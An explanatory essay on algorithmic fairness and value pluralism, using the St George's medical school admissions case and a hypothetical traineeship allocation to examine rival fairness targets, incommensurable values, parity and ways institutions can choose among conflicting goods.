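# Value conflict and pluralism in deciding what fair AI outcomes should be

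## Why fairer than today can mean several things

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems treat people justly when they help to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, an organ transplant or a visit from a benefits inspector. The field developed alongside machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers supply examples and a program derives a rule from them. Researchers first worried that a program given records of unjust past decisions would repeat the injustice. Preventing that requires a judgement about what a just result would be, as well as engineering, and people who agree that the present is unfair judge this differently.

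### How a trained system copies past decisions

Suppose a firm keeps ten years of job applications, each marked "hired" or "rejected". In supervised learning, which is machine learning from labelled examples like these, a program predicts the mark on each application, compares its prediction with the real mark, and adjusts its internal numbers to shrink the error. After enough rounds, it ranks new applicants much as the firm's recruiters would have. The procedure doesn't separate the recruiters' good reasons from their prejudices, since both help to predict the mark. Deleting the column for sex only partly helps. Xiang (2024) points out in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?* that large datasets contain many other details that correlate with such attributes, and a program can learn the old pattern from those.

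St George's Hospital Medical School in London unintentionally ran an early version of this experiment, without machine learning. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how Dr Franglen, who worked at the school, studied how colleagues chose whom to interview and wrote a program to score applicants in the same way. He kept modifying it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. Whatever their academic record, it gave lower scores to women and to applicants whose surname and birthplace suggested that they belonged to a racial minority. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been refused an interview solely because of their sex or apparent race. The program was, in the editorial's words, "merely reflecting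 that already in the system". The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated such cases, found the school guilty of discrimination. The government told the British Parliament that the school had accepted the finding and revised its procedures (Hansard, 1988).

Xiang calls AI a mirror, and a mirror can fail either by distorting what is in front of it or by accurately reflecting something unfair. In 2012 a Boston company released a phone app that detected potholes as people drove over them. Fewer people in poor neighbourhoods owned smartphones, so the resulting map showed too few of their potholes, and more phones there would have fixed it. The St George's program, however, already reproduced the panel's decisions fairly accurately, so better data about the panel's habits would only have made it a closer copy.

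### Three standards of judgement

Whether the St George's program was an improvement depends on what it is compared with. One baseline is the existing distribution of outcomes, meaning who was getting into London's medical schools. The school looks rather good by this standard, since 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at the Westminster Medical School, though Lowry and Macpherson warn that such percentages mean little unless one knows who applied. Compared with the existing human decision process, the panel it replaced, the program comes out about level, with less labour and perhaps more consistency, which was part of what Franglen had hoped for. It fails badly when compared with an ideal, such as the view that academic promise alone should earn an interview.

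These verdicts do not contradict each other, though people often argue as if they did. If someone complains that a system is unjust and the developer replies that "it is no worse than your own staff", the developer has compared the system with current practice without addressing whether it is unjust.

This section uses two terms to distinguish the standards. A system's *target* is the outcome, or distribution of outcomes, that its builders design it to produce and that others judge it against. The *status quo* is either the distribution of outcomes before the system is introduced or the human process behind it.

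### One hundred traineeships

A hypothetical case shows that the ideal of being fairer than today can mean several things. A firm offers 100 traineeships a year. In the past, 80 have gone to men and 20 to women. There are now 400 applicants, of whom 280 (70%) are men and 120 (30%) are women. A test that predicts job performance places 75 men and 25 women in the top 100. The town's population is half men and half women.

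| Places (men/women) | What the split matches | Value behind it | A male applicant's chance | A female applicant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | Past intake | Continuity | 28.6% | 16.7% |
| 75/25 | Top predicted performers | Merit | 26.8% | 20.8% |
| 70/30 | Applicants | Equal chances among applicants | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 50/50 | Population | Equal shares | 17.9% | 41.7% |

The firm has one target if it copies the past but three if it tries to improve on it, and each of the three gives up something that the others protect. With a 70/30 split of men to women, five men who scored in the top hundred on the test lose their places to five women who didn't. With a 50/50 split, twenty-five men lose their places this way, and a woman who applies is more than twice as likely to be chosen as a man who applies. A defender of equal shares will answer that the women who never applied count too,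 since the firm's reputation may have kept them away. A defender of merit will ask why the firm should make up for that by training weaker candidates.

All three camps agree that 20 women is too few and that 25 would be fairer, but they disagree about going higher. At 72 men and 28 women, the believer in merit thinks the firm has overshot, while the other two think it has further to go. All three can therefore support "fairer than today" without agreeing on what the split should be.

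Binns (2017) argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that "fairness", as computer scientists use it, is a placeholder for several long-disputed ideas about equality. One dispute is over whether people should have equal money, welfare, capability to do things, or standing as citizens. A traineeship brings some of each. Another dispute is over choice and luck. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's free choices and want to correct those that result from circumstances, so they need to know why so few women applied. Even knowing why may not settle whether the inequality is fair. A woman who did not apply because she looks after a sick parent made a choice, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to luck egalitarianism because it would leave such carers to bear the consequences.

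The right principle may also vary with the setting. Binns borrows Michael Walzer's idea of separate "spheres of justice". Most people accept tests for jobs but would reject them for voting, and a society might want airport searches to fall evenly on all groups even if their risks differed. Equality is also not always attractive when goods are scarce. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe ten people who each need five units of food to survive, with only forty units available. If the food is divided equally, each person gets four units and all ten die, but an unequal division can save eight.

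Hertweck and colleagues add that no real system meets its ideal exactly, whatever that ideal is, so fairness also depends on who its errors affect. Two firms might both try to select on merit and make equally many mistakes, but if the talented people one of them overlooks are mostly women, it has a fairness problem that the other lacks.

### Copying the status quo as a choice

A designer who avoids choosing among the three rival targets by training the system on the firm's records must still decide which status quo to copy. The old distribution of places and the old decision process are both faithful to the past, but they can give different results. Suppose that next year's applicants are 240 men and 160 women. Copying the old distribution gives women 20 places again. Copying the old decision process, in which men's and women's chances of getting a place were in the ratio 12 to 7, gives them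 28.

Copying cannot be neutral for a more general reason. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argue that any widely used technology makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, so its builders bear some responsibility for the balance. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of research on image generators, applies this idea to the choice of target. It treats matching real-world statistics as a value claim that needs a defence, just as an equal split does. Using the word "bias" does not avoid the value judgment either, since, as *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out, anyone who calls a pattern biased already has a baseline in mind.

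Copies also drift from the original. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports that, in experiments with 1,401 people, AI systems tended to amplify human biases and people who interacted with them became more biased. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate more, showed a larger bias than human participants when judging people's competence from their faces. Even a perfect copy could affect society by keeping it from changing. Using simulations of personal assistants that follow their users' past preferences, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies a risk of "value lock-in", in which people's views stop developing as they otherwise would. The mechanism is plausible, although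 the evidence comes from simulations rather than real societies.

Xiang points out that the underlying confusion is between two different tasks, predicting and deciding. A system that predicts who will be arrested again needs to reflect the habits of the police, biased or not, but one that decides who should get bail needs to set those habits aside. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models distinguish the two tasks. They wrote 697 scenarios with two equally qualified candidates, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalised group, and asked the models who was likely to come out ahead and who should. In one hiring scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white candidate would get the interview, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should get it. GPT-5.5 treated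 the two candidates as equal both times.

Bhargava and colleagues compared models across all the scenarios by subtracting the rate of equal verdicts on the "likely" question from the rate on the "should" question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Opus +0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, or about zero without the instruction to pick a single candidate. So a designer who leaves the target unstated gets whatever habit the chosen model has. Some of those habits have nothing to do with values. For example, when forced to choose between identical candidates, all six models in the study favoured the one listed first. The researchers also acknowledge that their standard of equal treatment is open to dispute, since under some theories of justice, the marginalised candidate should win a tie.

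The case for copying existing practice is still better than these objections make it look. Applicants and managers know roughly what existing practice does, and it has been applied to thousands of real cases, while a new target may do harm that nobody foresaw. Nobody elected the designer, either, and copying at least keeps the designer's opinions out of the hiring. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe a dilemma in which anyone who writes moral principles into a machine must either rely on personal beliefs, which may well be wrong, or find public principles, which are hard to come by. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviews the fear that a small group of developers will fix the values of powerful systems for people who do not share them. Copying can also be more honest. Silk (2024), in *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are*, notes that women hold about a tenth of chief executive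 posts in America's 500 largest companies, and worries that a system which portrays a more equal world will hide the problem from people who might have fixed it.

The argument from authority depends on where the status quo came from. Parliament had already passed the Race Relations Act by the time of the St George's case, so a designer who copied the panel was defying the legislature. In the traineeship case, the 80/20 split built up over time without anyone ever voting for it. The argument from predictability is stronger, but it is a reason to change things gradually and watch the results, not to leave them unchanged.

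Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, take the opposite view. They argue that human preferences regularly lead societies into dysfunction, so developers should train AI to meet a fixed minimum standard of competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. This standard would rule out copying an unlawful panel. It would not settle which of the firm's three improvements to pursue, because an honest, accurate and competent system could serve any of them, subject to local law. Kazeev and Phan accept this, and where people dispute the goal itself, they treat the choice as a legitimate trade-off above the minimum standard.

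### Two assumptions about data

People who share a value can still want different targets because they interpret the same data differently. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) described this problem mathematically in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. In their framework, the *construct space* contains the qualities a decision-maker would like to base decisions on, the *observed space* contains the available measurements, and the *decision space* contains the outcomes. For example, knowledge of a job belongs to the construct space, and years of experience, a rough measure of that knowledge, belongs to the observed space.

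Each space has a measure of distance, so that one can say how alike two people are. A rule *f* is fair, on their definition, if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions. For small thresholds ε and ε′:

if *d*(x, y) ≤ ε, then *d*′(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

where *d* is the distance between two people's true qualities and *d*′ the distance between the decisions about them. The difficulty is that a program never has the true qualities to work with. It has measurements, and somebody must assume something about how the two are related.

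Friedler and colleagues found two such assumptions in the research. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the gap between any two people's measurements is nearly the same as the gap between their true qualities. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups are essentially alike in their true qualities, so any gap between groups in the data must come from the measuring. They proved that a method can guarantee similar decisions for similar people only under the first assumption. Methods that even out results between groups make sense under the second. Nearly all published methods rely on one or the other, usually implicitly.

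Three managers at the firm could care only about merit and still set different targets. The first trusts the test and wants 75 men and 25 women among the 100 trainees. The second believes that the men and women who apply are equally able, concludes that the test underrates women, and expects the best 100 applicants to be 70 men and 30 women. The third believes that men and women across the whole town are equally able and that the firm's reputation distorts the pool of applicants, so she wants the firm to recruit more widely until 50 of its trainees are women, up from 20 in the past.

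The firm often can't check whether its test scores are accurate, because every check on one measurement needs another measurement. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains that the true quantity typically can't be measured. Police forces, for example, record arrests, not offences, and if they arrest one group more readily for the same crime, the figures will differ even where behaviour does not. The firm might compare its trainees' test scores with their later ratings, but the supervisors who give those ratings may share the bias in question, and the applicants it turned away have no ratings.

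Sometimes a better measure exists. Xiang recalls a health-care algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care as a stand-in for their need. Researchers could show that it underrated Black patients' need by comparing similarly sick patients and finding that the Black patients had received less care. Evidence can settle the matter when there is a second measure that direct. But some people hold "we're all equal" as a policy rather than a claim about the data. They think an employer ought not to count differences that come from unequal schooling, even if the differences are real, so evidence cannot settle the matter for them.

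### Whether improvement needs an ideal

If the ideal is so contested, perhaps the firm can do without one. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) draw on the distinction in political philosophy between ideal and non-ideal theory. *Ideal theory* starts by describing a perfectly just world, then treats each gap between that world and ours as an injustice to reduce. They argue that most technical work on fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. The researcher picks something that would be equal between groups in a fair world, measures the inequality, and alters the algorithm to reduce it.

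A measure of fairness can go wrong in several ways. It can miss whatever its designers left out. A judge who refuses parole to every defendant without reading the files treats all groups identically but wrongs them all. Similar gaps between groups can also have different causes. In American universities, Black students are under-represented relative to white students because of a long history of discrimination, while East Asian students are over-represented despite such a history. A simple rule of equal rates would count both gaps as unfair.

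Closing a gap without asking what caused it can do harm, as an analysis of real admissions data from a computer science graduate programme showed. The analysis examined methods that must admit men and women at equal rates without using an applicant's gender. These methods equalise the rates by favouring applicants with characteristics more common among women, such as an interest in human–computer interaction, a subfield that already has many women. This put women who applied to work in machine learning, where there were few women, at a disadvantage. A fairness measure also doesn't determine who should repair a disparity that has built up over decades through schools, universities and employers.

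*Non-ideal theory* begins at the other end, with an injustice that people actually complain of. Its practitioners, in Anderson's phrase, "seek a causal explanation of the problem" and ask who has the power and the duty to change it. They still use ideals, but as hypotheses about what might help, which they revise if the remedy fails. (Amartya Sen's argument that one can compare two arrangements without knowing the perfect one belongs to the same family.)

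This approach is surprisingly useful in the firm's case. Every year at least five women in the test's top hundred fail to get a place. Suppose this is because recruiters mark down any application with a career break. That practice is unfair by the standards of merit, equal chances and equal shares, and the firm can stop it immediately even if its directors still disagree about what the perfect workforce would be. The small number of women who apply is a harder problem, because its causes may lie partly in schools the firm does not run.

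Past the twenty-fifth woman, however, the method is not enough on its own. Fazelpour and Lipton acknowledge that one then requires "a basis for deciding which among competing discrepancies to focus on", and they take the proofs that certain fairness measures cannot all hold at once as a sign of how pressing that need is. Deciding which complaints are reasonable also takes a value judgement. The man whom the test ranks ninety-eighth, and who loses his place under 70/30, has a complaint too. Improving a bad arrangement requires some view about whose complaint comes first, even though it doesn't require a picture of the perfect arrangement.

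### Four kinds of disagreement

In the long dispute over risk scores in criminal justice, people used the word "fairness" for different concepts and talked past each other. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) argue in *This Thing Called Fairness* that separating the concepts lets people find out where they disagree. The firm's directors could separate the concepts in their own dispute too.

Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether the test predicts women's performance as well as men's, or whether the firm's advertisements put women off. Research can narrow these questions even when it cannot settle them. Some of the disagreement is about which values matter at all. One director thinks the make-up of the town should not concern a firm, and another thinks a large local employer owes something to everyone who lives there. More data would not change either director's mind, though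 an argument might.

Two directors can also agree on the facts, and agree that merit and equal shares both matter, but disagree about how much weight each should get. One would pass over five of the top hundred to bring in five more women, while the other would stop at two. Philosophers who accept value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that can conflict and cannot be reduced to one, expect such disputes to persist even among well-informed people acting in good faith.

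The remaining disagreement is about who may decide: the directors, the company that sold the software, the legislature, or the people who apply. Gabriel and Ghazavi care most about this question. Much technical work tries to align an AI system with a single user's wishes, but they argue for *social value alignment*, in which a system follows principles that the people it affects would widely endorse. They say evidence and reason will not persuade everyone of one moral theory, so unless people work out principles together, some will impose their views on the rest. Those affected have a right to be heard, and they are also likely to notice things that designers miss.

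A widely endorsed view can still be wrong, as Gabriel and Ghazavi's own example shows. The Moral Machine experiment asked millions of people how a self-driving car should choose between lives in an emergency, and respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to people of higher status. Few moral philosophers would defend that. Kazeev and Phan raise the same worry about procedures in general, since a fair negotiation among parties with bad enough values will endorse those values. Some limits on what a public may choose therefore seem necessary, and somebody has to set them. Even within those limits, choosing the right people to decide doesn't settle what they should decide. A board, a court or a town meeting that takes over the firm's traineeships still has to decide how many of the top hundred it would pass over, and for what purpose.

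## How pluralist ethics deals with conflicting values

Value pluralists think that the basic values do not reduce to one, so they accept that a board deciding how many top-scoring applicants to pass over may find no formula that settles the number. Value monists think that all values reduce to one, such as pleasure or happiness, so measurement could in principle settle every conflict. Pluralists still think some answers are better than others, and they try to work out which answers to rule out and how to choose among the rest.

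### Goods that collide

In his 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin attacked the old belief that all genuine values must ultimately be compatible. He argued that ordinary experience doesn't support this belief, because people face choices between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", such as liberty and equality, justice and generosity, or loyalty to the public and loyalty to friends. Even a good choice means giving up something of real worth. Berlin also thought the belief was dangerous, because anyone convinced that a final solution exists can justify almost any sacrifice to reach it.

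Berlin makes several claims that Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, helps to separate. Values may be incompatible, so that nobody can achieve all of them fully. They may also be irreducible, with no "supervalue" of which each is an instance. And they may lack a common scale. Berlin rejected such a scale because it would turn moral decision into an operation "which a slide rule could, in principle, perform". Incompatibility is the easiest to establish, but it doesn't rule out monism. A family with one week's holiday can't spend it both at the beach and in the mountains, yet a monist can tell them to go wherever they would have more pleasure. Pluralists therefore need irreducibility as well. Chang reports that most philosophers find monism implausible, but adds that the dispute depends on how to tell one value from two, and that philosophers have made little progress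 on this.

W. D. Ross had reached a similar position about duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). His basic duties, which he called prima facie duties, include keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning favours, distributing benefits justly, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. Each counts for or against an act, and what a person ought to do depends on all the duties that apply. Someone who has promised to meet a friend should still stop to help accident victims on the way. The promise still counts, which is why the friend deserves an explanation. Ross thought the duty not to harm was generally stricter than the duty to help, but he offered no formula for weighing duties against each other. A firm that has unfairly given women lower scores for years has a duty to repair that wrong and a duty to judge this year's applicants justly.

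In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Bernard Williams compared conflicting obligations with conflicting beliefs. A person who discovers that two of her beliefs contradict each other, and decides that one is false, has no reason to keep believing it. But deciding to act on one of two conflicting obligations does not show that the other was mistaken, so regret makes sense, and often an apology or compensation does too. Philosophers call what is left of the unmet obligation a moral remainder.

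Regret is weaker evidence for pluralism than it looks. James Griffin pointed out that people miss whatever they cannot replace (Andersson and Hsieh 2025, *Incommensurable Values*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone who clearly prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate, and a monist can explain that. Monists have more trouble with what one person owes another. The political philosopher John Rawls objected that one person's benefit does not compensate a different person for a hardship. If the traineeship firm turns away the man the test ranked ninety-eighth, the benefit to the woman who takes his place does not compensate him.

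### Relativism and reasonable disagreement

Pluralism differs from relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, distinguishes the two by rational constraints, since a pluralist holds that some things cannot count as moral values at all. Berlin similarly thought that some rules, such as those against punishing people under retroactive laws or massacring minorities, had become so much a part of normal human life that no court or sovereign could abolish them. A pluralist can therefore say that the admissions panel at St George's did wrong by marking applicants down for their surnames, because doing so served no value that needed weighing against academic promise.

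Pluralism also differs from the observation that people hold many opinions. Disagreement doesn't show that a question has several correct answers, since people have disagreed about the age of the Earth, which has only one. Values could also conflict in a society whose members agreed about everything, because even a single judge can feel the pull of both justice and mercy when sentencing a prisoner.

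In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls explains reasonable disagreement, in which informed people arguing in good faith go on disagreeing about how to live, by several causes he calls the burdens of judgement. The evidence is complex, and people who agree on which considerations matter still weigh them differently. Moral concepts are vague at the edges, and each person's experience shapes how they apply them. This account of disagreement between people does not imply that there are several basic values. A strict utilitarian, who thinks only happiness matters, and a Catholic can both accept it while each thinks the other mistaken but not unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) makes the same distinction, separating moral value pluralism from political pluralism, which concerns the limits that governments may place on people's freedom to live by their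 values.

A state that enforced one complete moral doctrine would have to coerce reasonable citizens who rejected it. Rawls therefore looked for an *overlapping consensus* on principles of justice that people with different doctrines can each endorse for their own reasons. For example, a believer may support religious freedom because forced faith is worthless, while a utilitarian may support it because persecution causes misery. Their agreement is more stable than a truce, which either side would break once it became strong enough to win.

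At the traineeship firm, the believers in merit, equal chances and equal shares have an overlapping consensus up to the twenty-fifth woman, but disagree after that. Rawls also did not design the idea for firms. In *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, Michelson (2023) notes that Rawls wrote his principles for the basic structure of society, and that it is unclear how they apply to problems as specific as predicting who will reoffend.

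### When options resist ranking

Two values are *incommensurable* when they share no unit of measurement. Nobody can say, for example, that fairness is worth twenty units more than pleasure. Two options are *incomparable*, on the usual definition, when neither is better and they are not equally good. Writers often use the two words interchangeably, which causes trouble because options can be comparable even when the values they involve are incommensurable. Many choices between incommensurable values are easy. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the diagonal is plainly longer. Similarly, no unit measures what an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's life, but Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, can easily say which adds more.

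The main argument that some options do escape ranking is the *small-improvement argument*. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, used it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) about a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. With Chang's steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other for this person.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
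3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, and the improved legal career would beat the musical one. By step 3 it does not, so the original careers are not equally good.
5. Therefore neither career is better, and they are not equally good.

A pair of scales shows the idea behind step 4. If two objects balance exactly, adding a feather to one side tips the beam, so if the feather makes no difference, the objects were not exactly balanced.

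One reply is that the person simply doesn't know which career is better. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, responds with the example of a drinker who finds that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still doesn't taste better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so there is little about it that she could fail to know. Chang concedes that a sceptic could accept this about drinks and deny it about careers or ways of distributing goods, so she adds the example of a university committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Anyone who thinks such committees are always wrong must explain why careful people keep making the same mistake. This shifts the burden of proof to the sceptic but doesn't quite settle the matter, since a committee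 might feel equally sure if one philosopher were better by a margin too fine for anyone to detect.

The philosopher and economist John Broome suggests instead that "better than" may be vague, as "bald" is. Some men are borderline cases of baldness, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald. Perhaps the two careers are a borderline case of "better", so that it is neither true nor false that the law is the better choice. Broome's formal argument for this relies on a principle to which critics have found many counterexamples. The general view does not depend on that argument, and it assumes little that is new, since everyone already accepts that words can be vague.

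The usual definition of incomparability assumes that two comparable things must be better, worse or equal, as two lengths must be longer, shorter or equal. Chang argues for a fourth relation, *parity*. Suppose the small-improvement argument shows that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Mozart is still comparable with a very bad sculptor, because he is clearly more creative. Now suppose the sculptor improves in small steps, each in one respect only, until he is as creative as Michelangelo. If no such step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Since neither is more creative and they are not equal, they must be on a par.

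The weak point in Chang's argument is the assumption about small steps. It resembles the assumption in the old puzzle that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, which seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Chang denies that her argument works this way, but several critics disagree.

The dispute affects how one should choose. When options are equally good, Chang says, a rational person may toss a coin. When they are incomparable, she thinks reason cannot guide the choice, and people just "plump" for one. When they are on a par, the difference between them is real and has some size, but it favours neither side. The chooser can then reason to a conclusion about how the options compare, but that conclusion does not select one.

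### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can reproduce the small-improvement pattern. Suppose the firm's directors score four procedures for choosing trainees out of ten for efficiency, meaning the work they can expect from the trainees, and for equality, meaning how evenly the places are spread. Procedure A picks the applicants with the highest test scores. A-plus does the same with a slightly more accurate test. B reserves some places for groups that now have few trainees. C lets managers choose after a quick look at the applications.

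The directors cannot agree on how much each value should count, but they do agree that neither should count for less than 30%. So the weight on efficiency, *w*, can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and each procedure's overall score is

*w* × efficiency + (1 − *w*) × equality

They call one procedure better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range.

| Procedure | Efficiency | Equality | Score at *w* = 0.3 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.7 |
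|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4.80 | 6.00 | 7.20 |
| A-plus | 9.1 | 3 | 4.83 | 6.05 | 7.27 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 5.60 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2.60 | 3.00 | 3.40 |

B beats A when the weight on efficiency is below 0.5 and loses to A when it is above, so the two are unranked. A-plus beats A at every weight, but it is also unranked against B, which scores higher when the weight on efficiency is below about 0.494. C loses to every other option. The directors can therefore discard A and C, but the table gives them no basis for choosing between A-plus and B.

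No single utility function can reproduce this ranking. A utility function, *u*, gives each option one number, with better options getting higher numbers. Since neither A nor B is better, *u*(A) must equal *u*(B). Since A-plus is better than A, *u*(A-plus) must be greater than *u*(A), and so greater than *u*(B). That would make A-plus better than B, which it is not. A set of utility functions, one for each weight, can reproduce the ranking if "better" means getting a higher number from every function in the set.

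Philosophers have similar models of parity. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) represents values as vectors, lists of numbers that each measure how good something is in one dimension. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity through preference. On his account, one option is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and the two are on a par if reason permits a preference either way. Each weight in the directors' range would then stand for one permissible preference. The same table would also suit directors who believe in a single correct weight but don't know what it is, or who think the correct weight is vague. The arithmetic proves that such a ranking is coherent, but not that real values behave this way. Adding up scores also ignores cases in which more of one good spoils the balance of the whole.

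The example also suggests how to reduce a conflict without completely resolving it. If the directors agreed after argument that efficiency should count for at least 55%, A-plus would beat B throughout the remaining range, even if they still disagreed about the exact figure. They could also improve the options. Raising A-plus from 3 to 5.3 on equality, perhaps by advertising more widely, would make it better than B at every weight. Raising only its efficiency could not do this, because the efficiency score would have to exceed 14 out of ten.

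### Ways to choose

A priority rule puts one value first and uses the other only to break ties. With efficiency first, the directors would adopt A-plus. They would also prefer A-plus to a procedure that scored 9 on efficiency and a perfect 10 on equality. They would be giving up seven points of equality to keep a tenth of a point of efficiency. Priority rules make sense for prohibitions such as the one on torture, but they are too extreme for most pairs of values.

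Thresholds are more moderate. Some moral philosophers hold that people should keep their promises until the consequences of doing so become grave enough, and only then let the consequences decide. The directors could require at least 4 on equality and then choose B, the most efficient procedure that qualifies. If they required at least 6 on efficiency and then chose the most equal procedure, A and A-plus would tie at 3 on equality, and the directors would need a further rule to pick A-plus, the more efficient of the two. A threshold is easy to announce and check, but the directors who disagreed about weights will also disagree about where to set it.

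Fixed weights always give an answer, but a close result looks as definite as any other. At equal weights, A-plus wins by 0.05, and a slightly different weight would have reversed that result. Publishing the results across the whole range of weights would let people see when a decision depended on the weight.

Ross preferred to judge case by case, quoting Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. Chang lists some aids that later philosophers have proposed, such as making a vague value more specific or drawing on practical experience of the values. A good judge notices things that the designer of a formula left out. But with case-by-case judgement, which the St George's panel used, two judges may treat identical applicants differently, and it is hard to check what moved them.

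Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) assigns different principles to different goods. Medical care should go to those who need it and offices to those qualified for them, and injustice arises when success in one sphere, especially in making money, brings advantages in the others. Michelson adapts this for machine learning, arguing that researchers should first identify the area of social life they are working in, then list the harms that could occur there, and only then choose a fairness measure. He compares predictions of reoffending, which courts use in bail decisions, with predictions of patients' needs. In both, poor proxies for the thing being predicted can wrong Black Americans, but the first case concerns equal treatment before the law and the second concerns equal access to care. The approach prevents people from using a measure in a setting where it makes no sense. It helps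 less where a good belongs to two spheres. A traineeship, for example, is a job, which suggests choosing by qualification, and also an education, which suggests spreading the opportunity.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen recommends comparing the options that are available. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. An egalitarian would give it to Bob and a libertarian to Carla. A utilitarian would probably lean towards Anne, who would enjoy it most, though Bob's poverty might make his gain larger. Sen thinks that each claim rests on a serious and impartial reason, and that there may be no perfectly just arrangement on which everyone would agree. People can still compare the available options without one, just as knowing that the Mona Lisa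 is the best painting in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí.

Sen also distinguishes *optimising* from *maximising*. An optimiser chooses an option at least as good as every other, and a maximiser chooses one that is not worse than any other. An optimiser therefore cannot choose between A-plus and B, but a maximiser may take either.

The remaining approach is to let a fair procedure decide, such as a vote, a lottery, a court, or Rawls's thought experiment of choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides one's own place in society. Procedures have well-known defects, and theorems limit what any voting rule can achieve. But procedures also give the losers a reason to accept the result even if they disagree with it. This makes them most useful late in a decision, after the directors have ruled out unlawful discrimination absolutely and discarded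 C because every other option beats it. Whichever option then wins a vote between A-plus and B will be defensible.

### What monists say in reply

Monists answer that pluralists weigh values on a single scale even if they deny it. When the directors choose B over A, they give up four points of efficiency for four points of equality, so they act as if a point of equality were worth at least a point of efficiency. Economists use choices of this kind to estimate the value governments place on a human life. Monists argue that if every choice implies an exchange rate, it would be more honest to state it.

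A single choice does not establish a rate, however. Choosing B over A is consistent with any weight on efficiency from 0.3 to 0.5. A rate can also describe a decision without having played any part in making it. Raz gives the example of a person who is offered money to leave a spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and he thinks this is because refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what companionship is. Chang doubts that this is a case of incomparability. If it were, neither side would rank above the other, yet people who turn down money for the sake of a friend seem to rank the friend much higher.

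The monist's better argument concerns waste. Suppose a hospital spends £1 million in one department to save one life, while ten people die in another department that could have saved them with the same sum. Moving the money would save nine more lives at no extra cost, and calling lives and money incommensurable doesn't justify leaving it where it is. A pluralist can agree, because the change saves more lives without hurting the budget, so it is better whatever the relative weight of lives and money. But an institution that makes thousands of decisions avoids such waste largely by using the same weight each time. It therefore has good reason to choose a weight, publish it and apply it consistently, even if no fact makes that weight the correct one. Monists are right here about how institutions should work, but we can't infer from this whether all values are really one.

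A related worry is that a pluralist can choose sensibly at every step and still end up worse off. The firm could start with A-plus, switch to B, which is not worse, and later switch to A, which is not worse than B but is worse than A-plus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome points out that choosing one career over another also means choosing it over inferior versions of the other. Likewise, when the firm gives up A-plus for B, it also turns down A. It can avoid ending up with A by remembering its earlier decisions.

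The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. An applicant rejected under B who would have won a place under A-plus may ask why the firm chose B, and "both were permissible" is a poor answer. Chang argues that when options are on a par, people can create a new reason for choosing one by committing themselves to it. This is attractive for someone choosing a career, who will live with the commitment. It works less well when someone else bears the burden, since a director's commitment to equality gives the unsuccessful applicant no reason to accept the result. The firm would do better to point to a fair vote, a published policy applied to everyone, or a law. It can also truthfully tell him that the choice had limits and that nobody could have defended C.

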